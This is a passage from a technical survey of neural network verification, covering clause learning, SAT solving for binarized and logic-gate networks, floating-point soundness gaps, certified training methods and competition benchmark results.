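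Some results got worse. Marabou found 575 counterexamples for safeNLP instead of 596, which cancelled nearly all of its gain in proofs there. On ACAS Xu it found the same 24 counterexamples but took 116 seconds on average instead of 53. Davis and Wu suggest that the new facts change the order of the search, which can by chance delay finding a counterexample. A proof has to cover every branch, so it depends less on the order.

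### Looking ahead before a split

A related technique uses simulated splits to choose which neuron to split next. A bad choice near the top of the tree forces the verifier to repeat much of the same work in both branches. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, shortlist 10 to 15 neurons, try each one two splits deep, and choose the best. They do this only for the first five rounds or levels of splitting, because each trial requires computing new bounds.

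In Marabou, a good split stabilises many neurons in both halves. If it stabilises *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other, its score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilises nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores 2.3. The uneven split would leave one half almost as hard as the original problem.

The largest gain was on a benchmark about patterns of neuron activity, where Marabou solved 47 of 235 questions, up from 30. That gain was sensitive to one depth setting, and changing it from 5 to either 4 or 6 reduced the count to 36. With a different base heuristic, lookahead raised the count on a computer-systems benchmark from 82 to 94 of 120. On the four groups of MNIST networks, the changes ranged from three fewer solved questions to eleven more. Lookahead wastes time on easy questions, one of which took 2.5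 seconds instead of 0.2, but it cut the time for a hard one from 538 seconds to 66.

α,β-CROWN again gained less. Lookahead solved at most one more question per benchmark, although proofs that needed branching were 15% to 24% faster on average. Here part of the reason is known. α,β-CROWN's usual heuristic already tries candidate neurons one split ahead, so the new method only adds a second level.

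### Why Marabou gained more than α,β-CROWN

Inprocessing also helped Marabou far more than α,β-CROWN. The comparison is uncontrolled because the networks, machines and time limits differed, but it still allows a rough test of several explanations.

α,β-CROWN had less room to improve, since it had left only 9 to 35 questions open on each benchmark. But it also settled a smaller share of what was open. Inprocessing removed 6% to 15% of its timeouts, compared with 63% of Marabou's on ACAS Xu and 30% on MNIST. On safeNLP, Marabou's timeouts fell by only 1%.

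Pruning branches may save little time on a GPU, because a GPU handles many branches at once. The measurements fit this explanation. On CNN-B-Adv, inprocessing cut the branches of α,β-CROWN, which runs on a GPU, by 71% but its time by only 10%. For Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, branches on ACAS Xu fell by 54% and time by 47%. The explanation is an inference, since nobody has run the same verifier on the same questions with different batch sizes.

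Another possibility is that Marabou gained mainly from better bounds, not from clauses. Davis and Wu counted how often each part of their method succeeded, but did not test the effect of removing each part. In Marabou, probing a neuron improved about four bounds on average on ACAS Xu and three on MNIST, compared with only 0.25 to 0.35 in α,β-CROWN, which starts with tighter bounds. The check against known clauses refuted about 1% of the branches it examined in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN, so by that measure clauses contributed more in α,β-CROWN, even though it gained less.

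The MNIST results support the same conclusion. Marabou's MNIST proofs averaged only about 13 branches, which left little search for clauses to prune. The clause-shortening step ran on just 16 MNIST questions, but the number of proofs rose by 35, so most of the extra proofs must have come from something else, most likely the improved bounds.

The time needed to compute bounds also limits how much a verifier can learn. Dividing branches by time gives about 12 branches per second for Marabou on ACAS Xu and 500 for α,β-CROWN on CNN-B-Adv. In the restart experiment by Zulkoski and colleagues, a SAT solver on its standard schedule went through about 15,000 conflicts per second. The machines and problems differ, but the SAT solver's rate is over a thousand times Marabou's. A verifier therefore has far fewer failures to learn from. But each branch that a clause removes saves much more computation,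 so slow bounds alone don't explain why clause learning helps so little.

Clause length probably matters too, but nobody has measured how much search a typical learned clause saves in a verifier, or how the saving depends on the clause's length. BICCOS shows that shortened clauses are useful, but α,β-CROWN could use the implication graph to shorten only 16% to 47% of the clauses it tried.

Clause learning carries over from SAT solving to trained networks without changes to the networks, and it has improved both kinds of verifier. But the improvements are mostly a few percentage points in α,β-CROWN and a factor of 2.5 to 6 in Marabou, far short of the speed-ups of up to a hundredfold that CDCL brought to SAT solving. One possible explanation is that clause learning for networks is still immature, which the steady progress since NeuralSAT supports. The other is that trained networks produce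 less useful clauses than circuits do, and the low rate at which clauses refute branches gives this some support.

### Reusing clauses across questions

Clause learning may help more when a verifier has to answer many related questions. Verifiers normally discard their learned clauses after each question. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps them when the next question concerns the same network and its input region and set of bad outputs both lie within those of the earlier question.

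Suppose an engineer wants to know how much an image can change before the network's answer changes. The verifier tries ε = 0.1, finds a counterexample, and then tries 0.05. The box of inputs allowed at 0.05 lies inside the box for 0.1, so any combination of phases that the clauses from 0.1 rule out is still impossible. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.05 and then tries 0.075, it can reuse the clauses from 0.1 but not those from 0.05, because the box for 0.075 contains inputs that the search at 0.05 did not cover.

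When the verifier proves a property, the proof covers every refinement, so no further search is needed. Useful clauses therefore come from searches that ended in a counterexample or ran out of time.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on three tasks: finding the largest safe ε, splitting an input region into smaller ones, and finding a minimal set of input features that guarantees the network's answer. The largest speed-up was 1.9 times. Davis and Wu suggest carrying their implication graph from one question to the next as well, but nobody has tried this yet.

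Clauses learned for the box of inputs around one image can't be reused for the box around another, because neither box contains the other. A verifier certifying a classifier on a thousand photographs therefore has to start over for each one, whereas IC3 can accumulate clauses throughout a hardware proof.

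## Binarized networks: SAT solvers applied to trained models

In a binarized network, the weights and the outputs of the neurons are all +1 or −1, so a SAT solver can analyze the whole network as a circuit. This avoids the real-number arithmetic that makes each step of a ReLU verifier's search slower than a SAT solver's. Engineers use binarized networks on phones and embedded devices because they need little memory and run quickly.

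Binarized networks also help separate two suspected obstacles to verification. Ordinary networks, unlike circuits, compute with continuous values and are trained rather than designed. Binarized networks are discrete but still trained. If SAT solvers handled them as easily as they handle circuits, that would suggest that continuous values were the main obstacle.

### One neuron as a count

A binarized neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a bias, and outputs +1 if the total is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Take five inputs with weights (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) and a bias of −0.6. Each product is +1 if the input agrees with its weight and −1 if it doesn't. With *a* agreements, the total is

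*a* − (5 − *a*) − 0.6 = 2*a* − 5.6,

which is at least 0 when *a* ≥ 2.8. Since *a* is a whole number, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least three inputs agree with their weights. Binarized networks usually also rescale the total with real-valued constants, a step called batch normalisation. This only moves the threshold or reverses the comparison, so the neuron still compares a count with a whole number.

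In Boolean terms, the output y is true exactly when at least three of the literals x1, ¬x2, x3, x4 and ¬x5 are true. Writing this directly takes 20 clauses. Ten of them require y to be true if any three of the literals are true, for example (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ y). The other ten require at least one of any three literals to be true if y is true. But the number of clauses grows rapidly as the neuron gets wider. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2·10²⁹ clauses.

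*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) used a more compact encoding that keeps a running count in extra variables. The table shows the values of these variables for the inputs (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1).

| Inputs counted so far | Latest input agrees? | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | true | false | false |
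| 2 | no | true | false | false |
| 3 | no | true | false | false |
| 4 | yes | true | true | false |
| 5 | yes | true | true | true |

Each entry depends only on the latest input and the row above, so a few short clauses define it. The bottom-right entry is the neuron's output. The encoding is exact, unlike the triangle relaxation of a ReLU.

### Why wide counts are hard for solvers

The running count needs about n·k extra variables for a neuron with n inputs and threshold k. A layer of 300 neurons, each with 500 inputs and a threshold near 250, needs about 37 million extra variables.

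Counts over many inputs also weaken unit propagation. A single false input determines the output of an AND gate, however many inputs the gate has. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, a solver must fix at least 50 inputs before it can infer the output. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds that inference from the output back to the inputs is weak too. Suppose a neuron needs at least two of three literals to be true for its output to be true, and one is already false. A solver that knows the output is true can infer that the other two literals are true, but it can infer nothing while the output is unknown.

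Solvers also find conflicts late. A formula that describes only the network is always satisfiable, because every input produces some output, so contradictions arise only from the conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. A solver that jumps between middle layers can therefore make many guesses before it discovers a mistake. The resulting clause is long, because if 50 agreements forced an output, it has to list all 50, and such clauses rarely prune much of the search.

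### Plain binarized networks

In their 2017 experiments, Narodytska and colleagues used networks with one layer of 200 neurons and three of 100, followed by an output layer. They tested local robustness on 200 images from each of three sets of handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by at most ε brightness steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The solver, Glucose, had 300 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images for which Glucose found a proof or a counterexample.

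| Images | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain digits | 180 | 187 | 191 |
| rotated digits | 179 | 193 | 196 |
| digits on photographic backgrounds | 191 | 107 | 104 |

The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, as large as many industrial formulas. An integer programming solver settled fewer questions in every column.

These are good results for 2017, but many of the answers were counterexamples. For digits on photographic backgrounds, the solver proved robustness for 138 images at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3 and 3 at ε = 5. The questions were also easier than the formula sizes suggest, because the network first turns each grey pixel into a single bit. A change of one brightness step can therefore flip only the pixels close to the cut-off.

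A second method split the network after its first block. It searched for outputs that the first block could produce, then checked whether the remaining blocks could turn them into a wrong label. If they could not, it identified which of those outputs were responsible and excluded that combination from the search, much as an interpolant summarises one part of a formula for another. This raised the number of settled questions for rotated digits to 197 or 198, but lowered it slightly for plain digits.

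The plain approach did not scale. In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues tried it on a network with 623,000 weights and hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, which was still very small by the standards of machine learning. They could not solve any of the questions about the network, mostly because generating the formula took more than 10 GB of memory.

### Training for sparse weights and small thresholds

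They then changed the training to set a binarized weight to 0 whenever the underlying real-valued weight was close to zero, which removes that input from the count. This left between 32,000 and 41,000 non-zero weights. Accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4% on plain digits and rose on the other two image sets. Glucose now settled at least 95% of the questions within 100 seconds in all but one of the settings tested.

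They also trained neurons to keep the same output throughout the permitted input region. This fixed the output of about 40% of the neurons and made the solver three to six times faster. But in one comparison, on plain digits at ε = 5, this training raised the number of images with a successful attack from 13 to 43 out of 100.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, improved both the training and the solver. They found that the earlier method left some layers dense. In one network, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% were zero in the first layer, whose weights the network reuses at every position in the image. Their training method spread the zeros more evenly. They also added a penalty for large thresholds. In their notation, a neuron checks whether at most b of its literals are true, and the penalty pushes the threshold b down towards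 5. A neuron with b = 0 is a NOR gate, so this training moves neurons closer to the logic gates that make up circuits.

The table shows the effect of training alone, because the solver was the same throughout. Each average covers 40 images, with a limit of one hour. Some runs in the slow cases hit that limit, so the true averages for those cases would be higher.

| Network and images | Training | Accuracy | Average time |
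|---|---|---|---|
| small, MNIST digits, ε = 0.1 | uneven zeros | 97.6% | 756 s |
| | even zeros | 97.4% | 0.002 s |
| large, MNIST digits, ε = 0.3 | average threshold 148 | 98.9% | 2,443 s |
| | average threshold 2.7 | 96.3% | 0.005 s |
| large, CIFAR-10 photographs, ε = 8/255 | average threshold 124 | 53.9% | 206 s |
| | average threshold 3.1 | 40.8% | 0.010 s |

(Here ε is a fraction of the full brightness range.)

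### Solvers that handle counts directly

The solver in these experiments, MiniSatCS, stores each neuron as a single count constraint instead of translating it into clauses. It counts the true and false literals and infers a value as soon as the counts determine it. Otherwise it works like any CDCL solver. On a sparse network for MNIST digits, Jia and Rinard found it more than a hundred times faster than the same solver without this change.

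Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) later built on this idea in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* and added proofs that a separate program can check. They put count constraints into CryptoMiniSat, a more modern solver, and kept the explanations for its inferences as short as possible. They used 960 robustness questions from earlier work, of which 125 have no counterexample and therefore need a proof. The table gives the results for those 125, with a time limit of 500 seconds.

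| Solver | Form of the constraints | Solved | Solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | linear inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | counts | 125 | 124 |

CaDiCaL, the SAT solver inside PICID, failed on more than a third of these questions when given them as clauses. As with multipliers, much of the progress came from representing the problem better for the solver, not from better general search.

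The proof checker is formally verified down to its machine code. During development, it exposed a bug that made the new solver derive wrong conclusions and would have been hard to find with conventional testing. Yang and colleagues write that no fully verified proof checker exists for ordinary networks.

A verifier can also estimate how many counterexamples a binarized network has. The method adds random constraints that each cut the set of counterexamples roughly in half. If m constraints leave n counterexamples, there were originally about n·2ᵐ. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Yang and colleagues obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions, each within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability. These estimates are useful for a network that isn't perfectly robust, because a counterexample rate of one in a million inputs matters less than a rate of one in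 ten.

### Whether continuity or training matters more

A discrete network can still be hard to verify. The network with 623,000 binary weights has only discrete values after its first step, yet the SAT solver could not verify it. The two small MNIST networks in Jia and Rinard's experiment have the same layers and almost the same accuracy, but one took several hundred thousand times as long to verify as the other. In these experiments, the structure that training leaves in a network affected the difficulty of verification far more than discreteness did.

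Continuity can help a verifier. A small change in a ReLU's input changes its output only slightly, so linear bounds are often tight on small regions. A binarized neuron's output jumps from −1 to +1 when the weighted sum of its inputs changes sign, so bounds on that sum are of little use unless they determine its sign. According to Jia and Rinard, binarized networks were even harder to verify than real-valued ones before their work.

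The networks that were easy to verify were also trained, and no engineer planned what each neuron should do, so these results do not show that trained networks are inherently hard to verify either. The difficulty seems to come from training that ignores verification. This supports the view that networks can be designed for verification, but not the view that ordinary networks will be easy to verify once solvers improve.

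Some of the speed came with a loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, even the mildest penalty on thresholds lowered accuracy from 54% to 41%. The penalty also made the network more resistant to attacks, but a classifier that mislabels most images has few uses.

Jia and Rinard also compared their networks with ReLU networks of the same architecture that others had trained for verification. They verified the binarized networks 338 to 2,441 times faster, including the time to set up each problem. But for the larger network and changes of up to 2/255, the binarized version classified 47% of photographs correctly and was provably robust on 30%, compared with 61% and 41% for the ReLU version. Verifiers and training methods for ReLU networks have since improved greatly. One ReLU network in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues classifies 84%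 correctly and is provably robust on 66% for changes of the same size, so binarized networks have lost much of the advantage they had in 2020.

### Traffic signs and logic gates

Larger binarized networks appear in the competition's 2023 traffic-sign benchmark. Postovan and Eraşcu designed the networks to recognise 43 types of German road sign (*Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2023). They argue that reasonable accuracy on this task requires convolutional layers, which add parameters.

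| Image size | Parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.5% |

The only fully binary network is also the least accurate, though its smaller images and different architecture may explain part of the gap. The other two keep some real numbers for batch normalisation. Such mixtures are common enough that other researchers extended the ReLU verifier Marabou to handle networks with both binarized and ordinary layers, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023).

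The benchmark has 45 questions with a time limit of 480 seconds each. They cover only three images per network, at five values of ε from 1 to 15 brightness steps. Answering all of them would establish little about how the classifiers behave on the road, where dirt, shadows and odd angles change images in other ways.

Networks of logic gates have even simpler neurons than binarized networks. Each neuron reads two bits and applies a function such as NAND or XOR. Gradient descent can't choose between gates directly, so training uses real-valued versions of them, like the polynomials in the algebraic proofs about multipliers. Each neuron starts as a weighted mixture of gates, and training adjusts the weights until a single gate can replace the mixture.

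A trained logic-gate network is a circuit, and each gate can be encoded in at most four short clauses. The circuit is also sparse by construction, because each gate has only two inputs. A gate in the sixth layer depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 of the network's inputs, whereas a neuron in a dense network depends on all of them from the first layer on. Fewer inputs and smaller thresholds helped binarized networks, and logic-gate networks take both changes to their limit.

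*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses SAT solving to check global robustness and fairness, whereas earlier work by Benamira and colleagues covered only local robustness. A typical fairness property is that changing only a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, never changes the network's output. Checking this means comparing two copies of one circuit, as in a miter. Any gate that doesn't depend on the changed attribute has the same value in both copies, so chip companies' equivalence-checking methods should apply directly. But the paper presents its work as a first step.

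### Proofs about the arithmetic that runs

A proof clearly guarantees more about a binarized network than about an ordinary one. Most verifiers for ordinary networks assume real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so adding 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in that order gives 0, but adding 1 last gives the correct answer, 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms of a sum in a different order from one run to the next.

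Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their bounds can still be wrong for the deployed network. Suppose a verifier bounds this sum by adding the 1 last. Its lower and upper bounds are both 1, which is correct for real numbers, but the deployed network may compute 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such cases exist whenever the hardware may add the terms in any order. If the order is fixed and the verifier follows it, interval bounds are safe.

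They also built networks that exploit the gap. A neuron that adds 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ can serve as a hidden switch because its output depends on how the computer performs the addition. Their networks detect features such as the order or precision of operations and change their answers in a particular environment. All the verifiers they tested missed this behaviour.

These networks were deliberately built to be malicious, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary network would violate a proved property. But in earlier work, Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to construct counterexamples for networks that an exact verifier had certified as robust. One remedy is to prove each property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but this requires a bound on that error for the hardware being used.

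The 2026 competition faced the same gap in judging counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, but a property that holds exactly can fail when the specification is relaxed. The new rules keep the small tolerance on the output but require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases may still depend on how the software rounds.

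A binarized neuron avoids rounding errors in its sum because it only counts. Single-precision numbers represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) exactly, so the order of addition doesn't affect a count below that. The deployed software must still use the same whole-number thresholds as the proof. If it computes batch normalisation in floating point instead, rounding could put a count that lies exactly at the threshold on the wrong side.

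## Networks trained, built or rewritten to change how hard they are to verify

Binarized networks became much easier to verify when researchers trained them to have few inputs per neuron and small thresholds. Engineers can also make ordinary ReLU networks easier to verify by changing how they train a network, which architecture they use, or how they represent the function it already computes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) lists two ways to scale up exact methods, better solvers and networks that are easier to verify.

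### Penalising unstable neurons

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for unstable neurons to the quantity that training minimises. Suppose bound propagation shows that a neuron's weighted sum lies between l and u. For a stable neuron they have the same sign, so their product is positive. The penalty is

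−tanh(1 + u·l),

which falls smoothly from 1 to −1 as the product rises, so gradient descent can reduce it.

| Bounds on the weighted sum | Product u·l | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (stable) | 3 | −1.00 |
| −0.1 to 2 | −0.2 | −0.66 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | −4 | 1.00 |

The penalty changes fastest around a product of −1 and is nearly flat below −4, so it acts mainly on neurons that are already close to stable.

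Solving linear programs for l and u at every training step would take far too long, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications. The simplest version overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer of their digit networks by 129%, and a refined version by up to 37%. But interval arithmetic never classifies an unstable neuron as stable, so the penalty applies to every neuron that could force the verifier to split.

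The penalty was added last, after several simpler changes. The table shows the effect of each step on a small network for MNIST digits, where each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1 of the brightness range. The starting point is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that an attack has altered. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved robust | Average time |
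|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | 99.2% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| penalty on the size of weights | 99.0% | 82% | 22 s |
| removal of tiny weights | 99.0% | 89% | 12 s |
| removal of neurons that rarely change state | 98.9% | 92% | 6.4 s |
| penalty on unstable neurons | 98.7% | 94% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers 100 images with a limit of one hour per image, and the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes per image. The verifier was an integer programming tool from 2018, and current ones would be faster on every row. Most of the gain in proofs came from sparse weights, which barely reduced accuracy. The stability penalty then made verification 13 times faster. For larger ε the speed-up was smaller, but at least fourfold. A heavier penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number with no penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy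 by one percentage point.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that their method preserves accuracy because most networks have more neurons than necessary, and they compare it to network compression. If so, the method should reduce accuracy more on harder tasks, where a network has less spare capacity. Their results for CIFAR-10 photographs fit this prediction.

| Largest change | Stability penalty | Accuracy | Withstands a strong attack | Proved robust |
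|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | no | 64.6% | 51.6% | 45.5% |
| 2/255 | yes | 61.1% | 49.9% | 45.9% |
| 8/255 | no | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| 8/255 | yes | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% |

The true share of images on which a network is robust lies between the values in the last two columns. At 8/255 the penalty narrowed the gap between them from 24 points to 6.5 but lowered the share that withstood the attack. The network became easier to verify and probably slightly less robust. At 2/255 the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and raised the share proved robust by only 0.4 points, although verification was faster.

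### Training on worst-case bounds

Other methods train directly on the bounds that a verifier would compute. Interval bound propagation, which Sven Gowal and colleagues developed into a training method in 2018, turns each training image into a box of permitted inputs. It uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the right label's score and an upper bound on each wrong label's score across the box, then adjusts the weights as if the network had produced those scores. If the right label's lower bound is higher than every wrong label's upper bound, the bounds prove robustness on that image without a search.

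This restricts what a network can learn, because interval bounds can be loose even when the network behaves well. The two-neuron network from the opening section shows how. Give its second input an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of y is 2, whatever w is. But each neuron on its own can reach 1 + w, so the interval bound is 2 + 2w. To prove with intervals that y never exceeds 2.5, training has to reduce w to 0.25. This weakens a useful feature, since at x1 = 0 the network outputs w·|x2|, which is w times the distance of x2 from zero. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of 2 + w and allows w = 0.5, and a verifier that splits the problem into cases allows w = 1. Training with looser bounds therefore excludes more functions that satisfy the property.

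In a large network, the same effect favours small weights and neurons that stay inactive. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, call this over-regularisation, meaning that training constrains the network more than the task requires. The SABR method reduces it by propagating smaller boxes than the network must finally handle. These smaller boxes do not guarantee a proof for the full box, so researchers verify SABR networks by branch and bound.

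Koller and colleagues wanted networks that a verifier can handle without splitting. They enclose the possible outputs in a zonotope, a shape that records how each value depends on shared sources of uncertainty. In the two-neuron network, the zonotope captures the cancellation of x2 that interval arithmetic misses. The training objective has one term for where the enclosure lies, which affects accuracy, and one for its size, which affects robustness. Training reduces the size by giving each point in the enclosure its own gradient, directed towards the centre. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to simultaneously train and verify a network that serves as a safety certificate for a physical system.

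MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes interval bounds with attacks. Its training objective is

(1 − α)·(loss on an attacked image) + α·(loss on the interval bounds),

where α is between 0 and 1. An attack finds one bad input but perhaps not the worst, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. Interval bounds can only overestimate it. The mixture lies in between, and α controls how far the training sacrifices flexibility for provability. With a low α, the network may be robust in ways that only an expensive search can prove.

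Training for one type of bound doesn't always help with another. Xiao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which two certification methods each worked much worse on networks trained for the other. Sparse weights and stable neurons help more generally because they reduce the work for any exact verifier.

### The cost in accuracy

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition. They represent the state of the art in certified training, which trains a network to have properties that a verifier can prove. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table uses figures reported by Ladner and colleagues. The wide networks have more units per layer. The last column adds the timeouts to the proofs, which gives the highest share of images on which each network could be robust.

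| Images, largest change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
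| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

Networks trained for accuracy alone exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, though usually with larger architectures. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by roughly ten percentage points at 2/255 and close to forty at 8/255. By comparison, chip designers who avoided hard-to-verify optimisations gave up about 2% of area and power.

At 2/255 the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer images. The wide network may still be the more robust of the two, because the upper limit on its robustness is higher and the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues also found that a larger network did slightly better but was harder to verify. On digits with ε = 0.3, their larger network withstood a strong attack on 93.3% of images, compared with 92.1% for the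 small one, but the verifier proved robustness for only 59.6% of images, compared with 80.7%. They had trained the larger network with cruder bounds, which may explain part of the difference.

Timeouts were far rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, but this does not show that training for a larger radius makes verification easier. Nobody has tested the 2/255 and 8/255 networks at the same radius, and their training settings may also have differed. The 8/255 networks also mislabelled over 40% of images before any perturbation, so fewer images needed a proof. Among correctly labelled images, the standard network still timed out less often at 8/255 (2.3%) than at 2/255 (7.9%).

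The 2,994 timeouts add up to about five weeks of running time. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since better training is of little practical use if nobody can establish the guarantees. He selected 60 questions for the competition. α,β-CROWN had earlier taken more than 100 seconds to settle 18 of them and had failed to settle another 18. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN. It found no proofs, so training on bounds had not removed the need for search on these questions.

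### One architecture trained three ways

The CORA benchmark comes closer to a controlled comparison. Koller and colleagues trained one architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, on three image datasets. They used ordinary training, interval bound propagation and their own set-based training on each dataset, producing nine networks. The competition had 180 questions about these networks, each with a 30-second limit. Ladner and colleagues report only totals for all nine networks, so their results can't be compared by training method.

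α,β-CROWN found 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs, and left 28 questions open. There were 60 specifications, each of which apparently applied to one network from each type of training. If so, ordinary training accounts for at most 60 of the counterexamples, and at least 67 of the 120 questions about the specially trained networks also had one. Most of these networks' failures to verify were therefore real failures of robustness, which no verifier could have changed.

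SuperSimple found 21 of the 25 proofs. We would expect this if the provable networks were mostly those trained to have tight bounds, but the totals aren't enough to confirm it. The experiment would be more informative if the organisers published proofs and timeouts for each type of training.

Other competition benchmarks also contain networks trained with verification in mind. Training used bound propagation for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, a small interval-bound term for one of the two vision transformers, and a penalty on weight size for the object detector. α,β-CROWN's results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about networks trained only for accuracy, as nearly all networks in use are.

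### An architecture with a fast verifier

Instead of training a network towards easy proofs, engineers can choose an architecture that guarantees them. In a two-level lattice network, the neurons compute a set of linear functions, take the smallest value within each of several groups, and output the largest of those minimums:

f(x) = the maximum over groups of (the minimum over the linear functions in the group).

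To prove that f never exceeds a limit b, a verifier looks for an input where f is above b. Such an input exists only if every linear function in some group is above b at that input. The verifier solves one linear program per group to check this, plus some extra checks for borderline cases. A network with 64 groups needs 64 main checks, however many inputs it has.

A lower limit is harder to prove. For f to fall below a, every group must contain at least one function below a. If 64 groups have two functions each, there are 2⁶⁴ ways to choose one from each group. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) uses geometry to avoid trying them all. With two inputs, each linear function equals a along a line (with more inputs, a plane or hyperplane), and 64 lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081 regions. The same functions are below a throughout a region, so the verifier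 only needs to go through the regions.

The difference between the two limits also appears in SAT. The search for a value above b is an "or" of "ands", which one can check part by part. The search for a value below a is an "and" of "ors", the form SAT solvers take as input. This second search is easy here only because there are few regions.

For n inputs and N linear functions, the number of regions grows roughly as Nⁿ/n!. This is polynomial in N if n is fixed, but already exceeds 10¹⁴ for 15 inputs and 64 functions. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), which proved an earlier polynomial bound, notes that such a bound is consistent with NP-hardness, because the usual encoding of a SAT formula needs one input for each variable.

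Ferlez and colleagues tested 240 lattice networks with two inputs and up to 16,384 neurons. Fast BATLLNN settled all of them in 17 seconds in total. With up to 300 seconds per network, the general verifiers nnenum, PeregriNN and α,β-CROWN settled 193, 186 and 153. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the general tools. Most of them could not accept the networks' natural form, so Ferlez and colleagues had to convert the networks into dense ones with many zero weights, a form they called highly suboptimal.

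General verifiers have since caught up, at least in the number of questions they can settle. Ferlez submitted 32 such networks to the competition, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled all 32, with time limits averaging ten minutes. Fast BATLLNN did not compete, so it may still be much faster. These networks also have only two inputs, which suits general verifiers because they can divide the input region into smaller parts.

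A lattice network can compute any function that a ReLU network can, but it may need to be far larger. For example, the output of a layer that computes 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding that output into another copy of the layer gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies use 40 neurons and produce a zigzag with 2²⁰ linear pieces, all different. A lattice network needs a separate linear function for each piece, so it must contain more than a million. Verification takes polynomial time in the size of the lattice network, but in this example that size grows exponentially with the size of the ReLU network.

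Ferlez and colleagues did not study how to convert existing networks, and *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* leaves open how much a lattice network of a given size can express. Lattice networks are most likely to be used as controllers, which often have few inputs and which engineers can build in this form from the start. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) proves that, for physical systems with linear dynamics, the exact set of states reachable in one step can be computed in time polynomial in the controller's size.

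### Making the same function harder to verify

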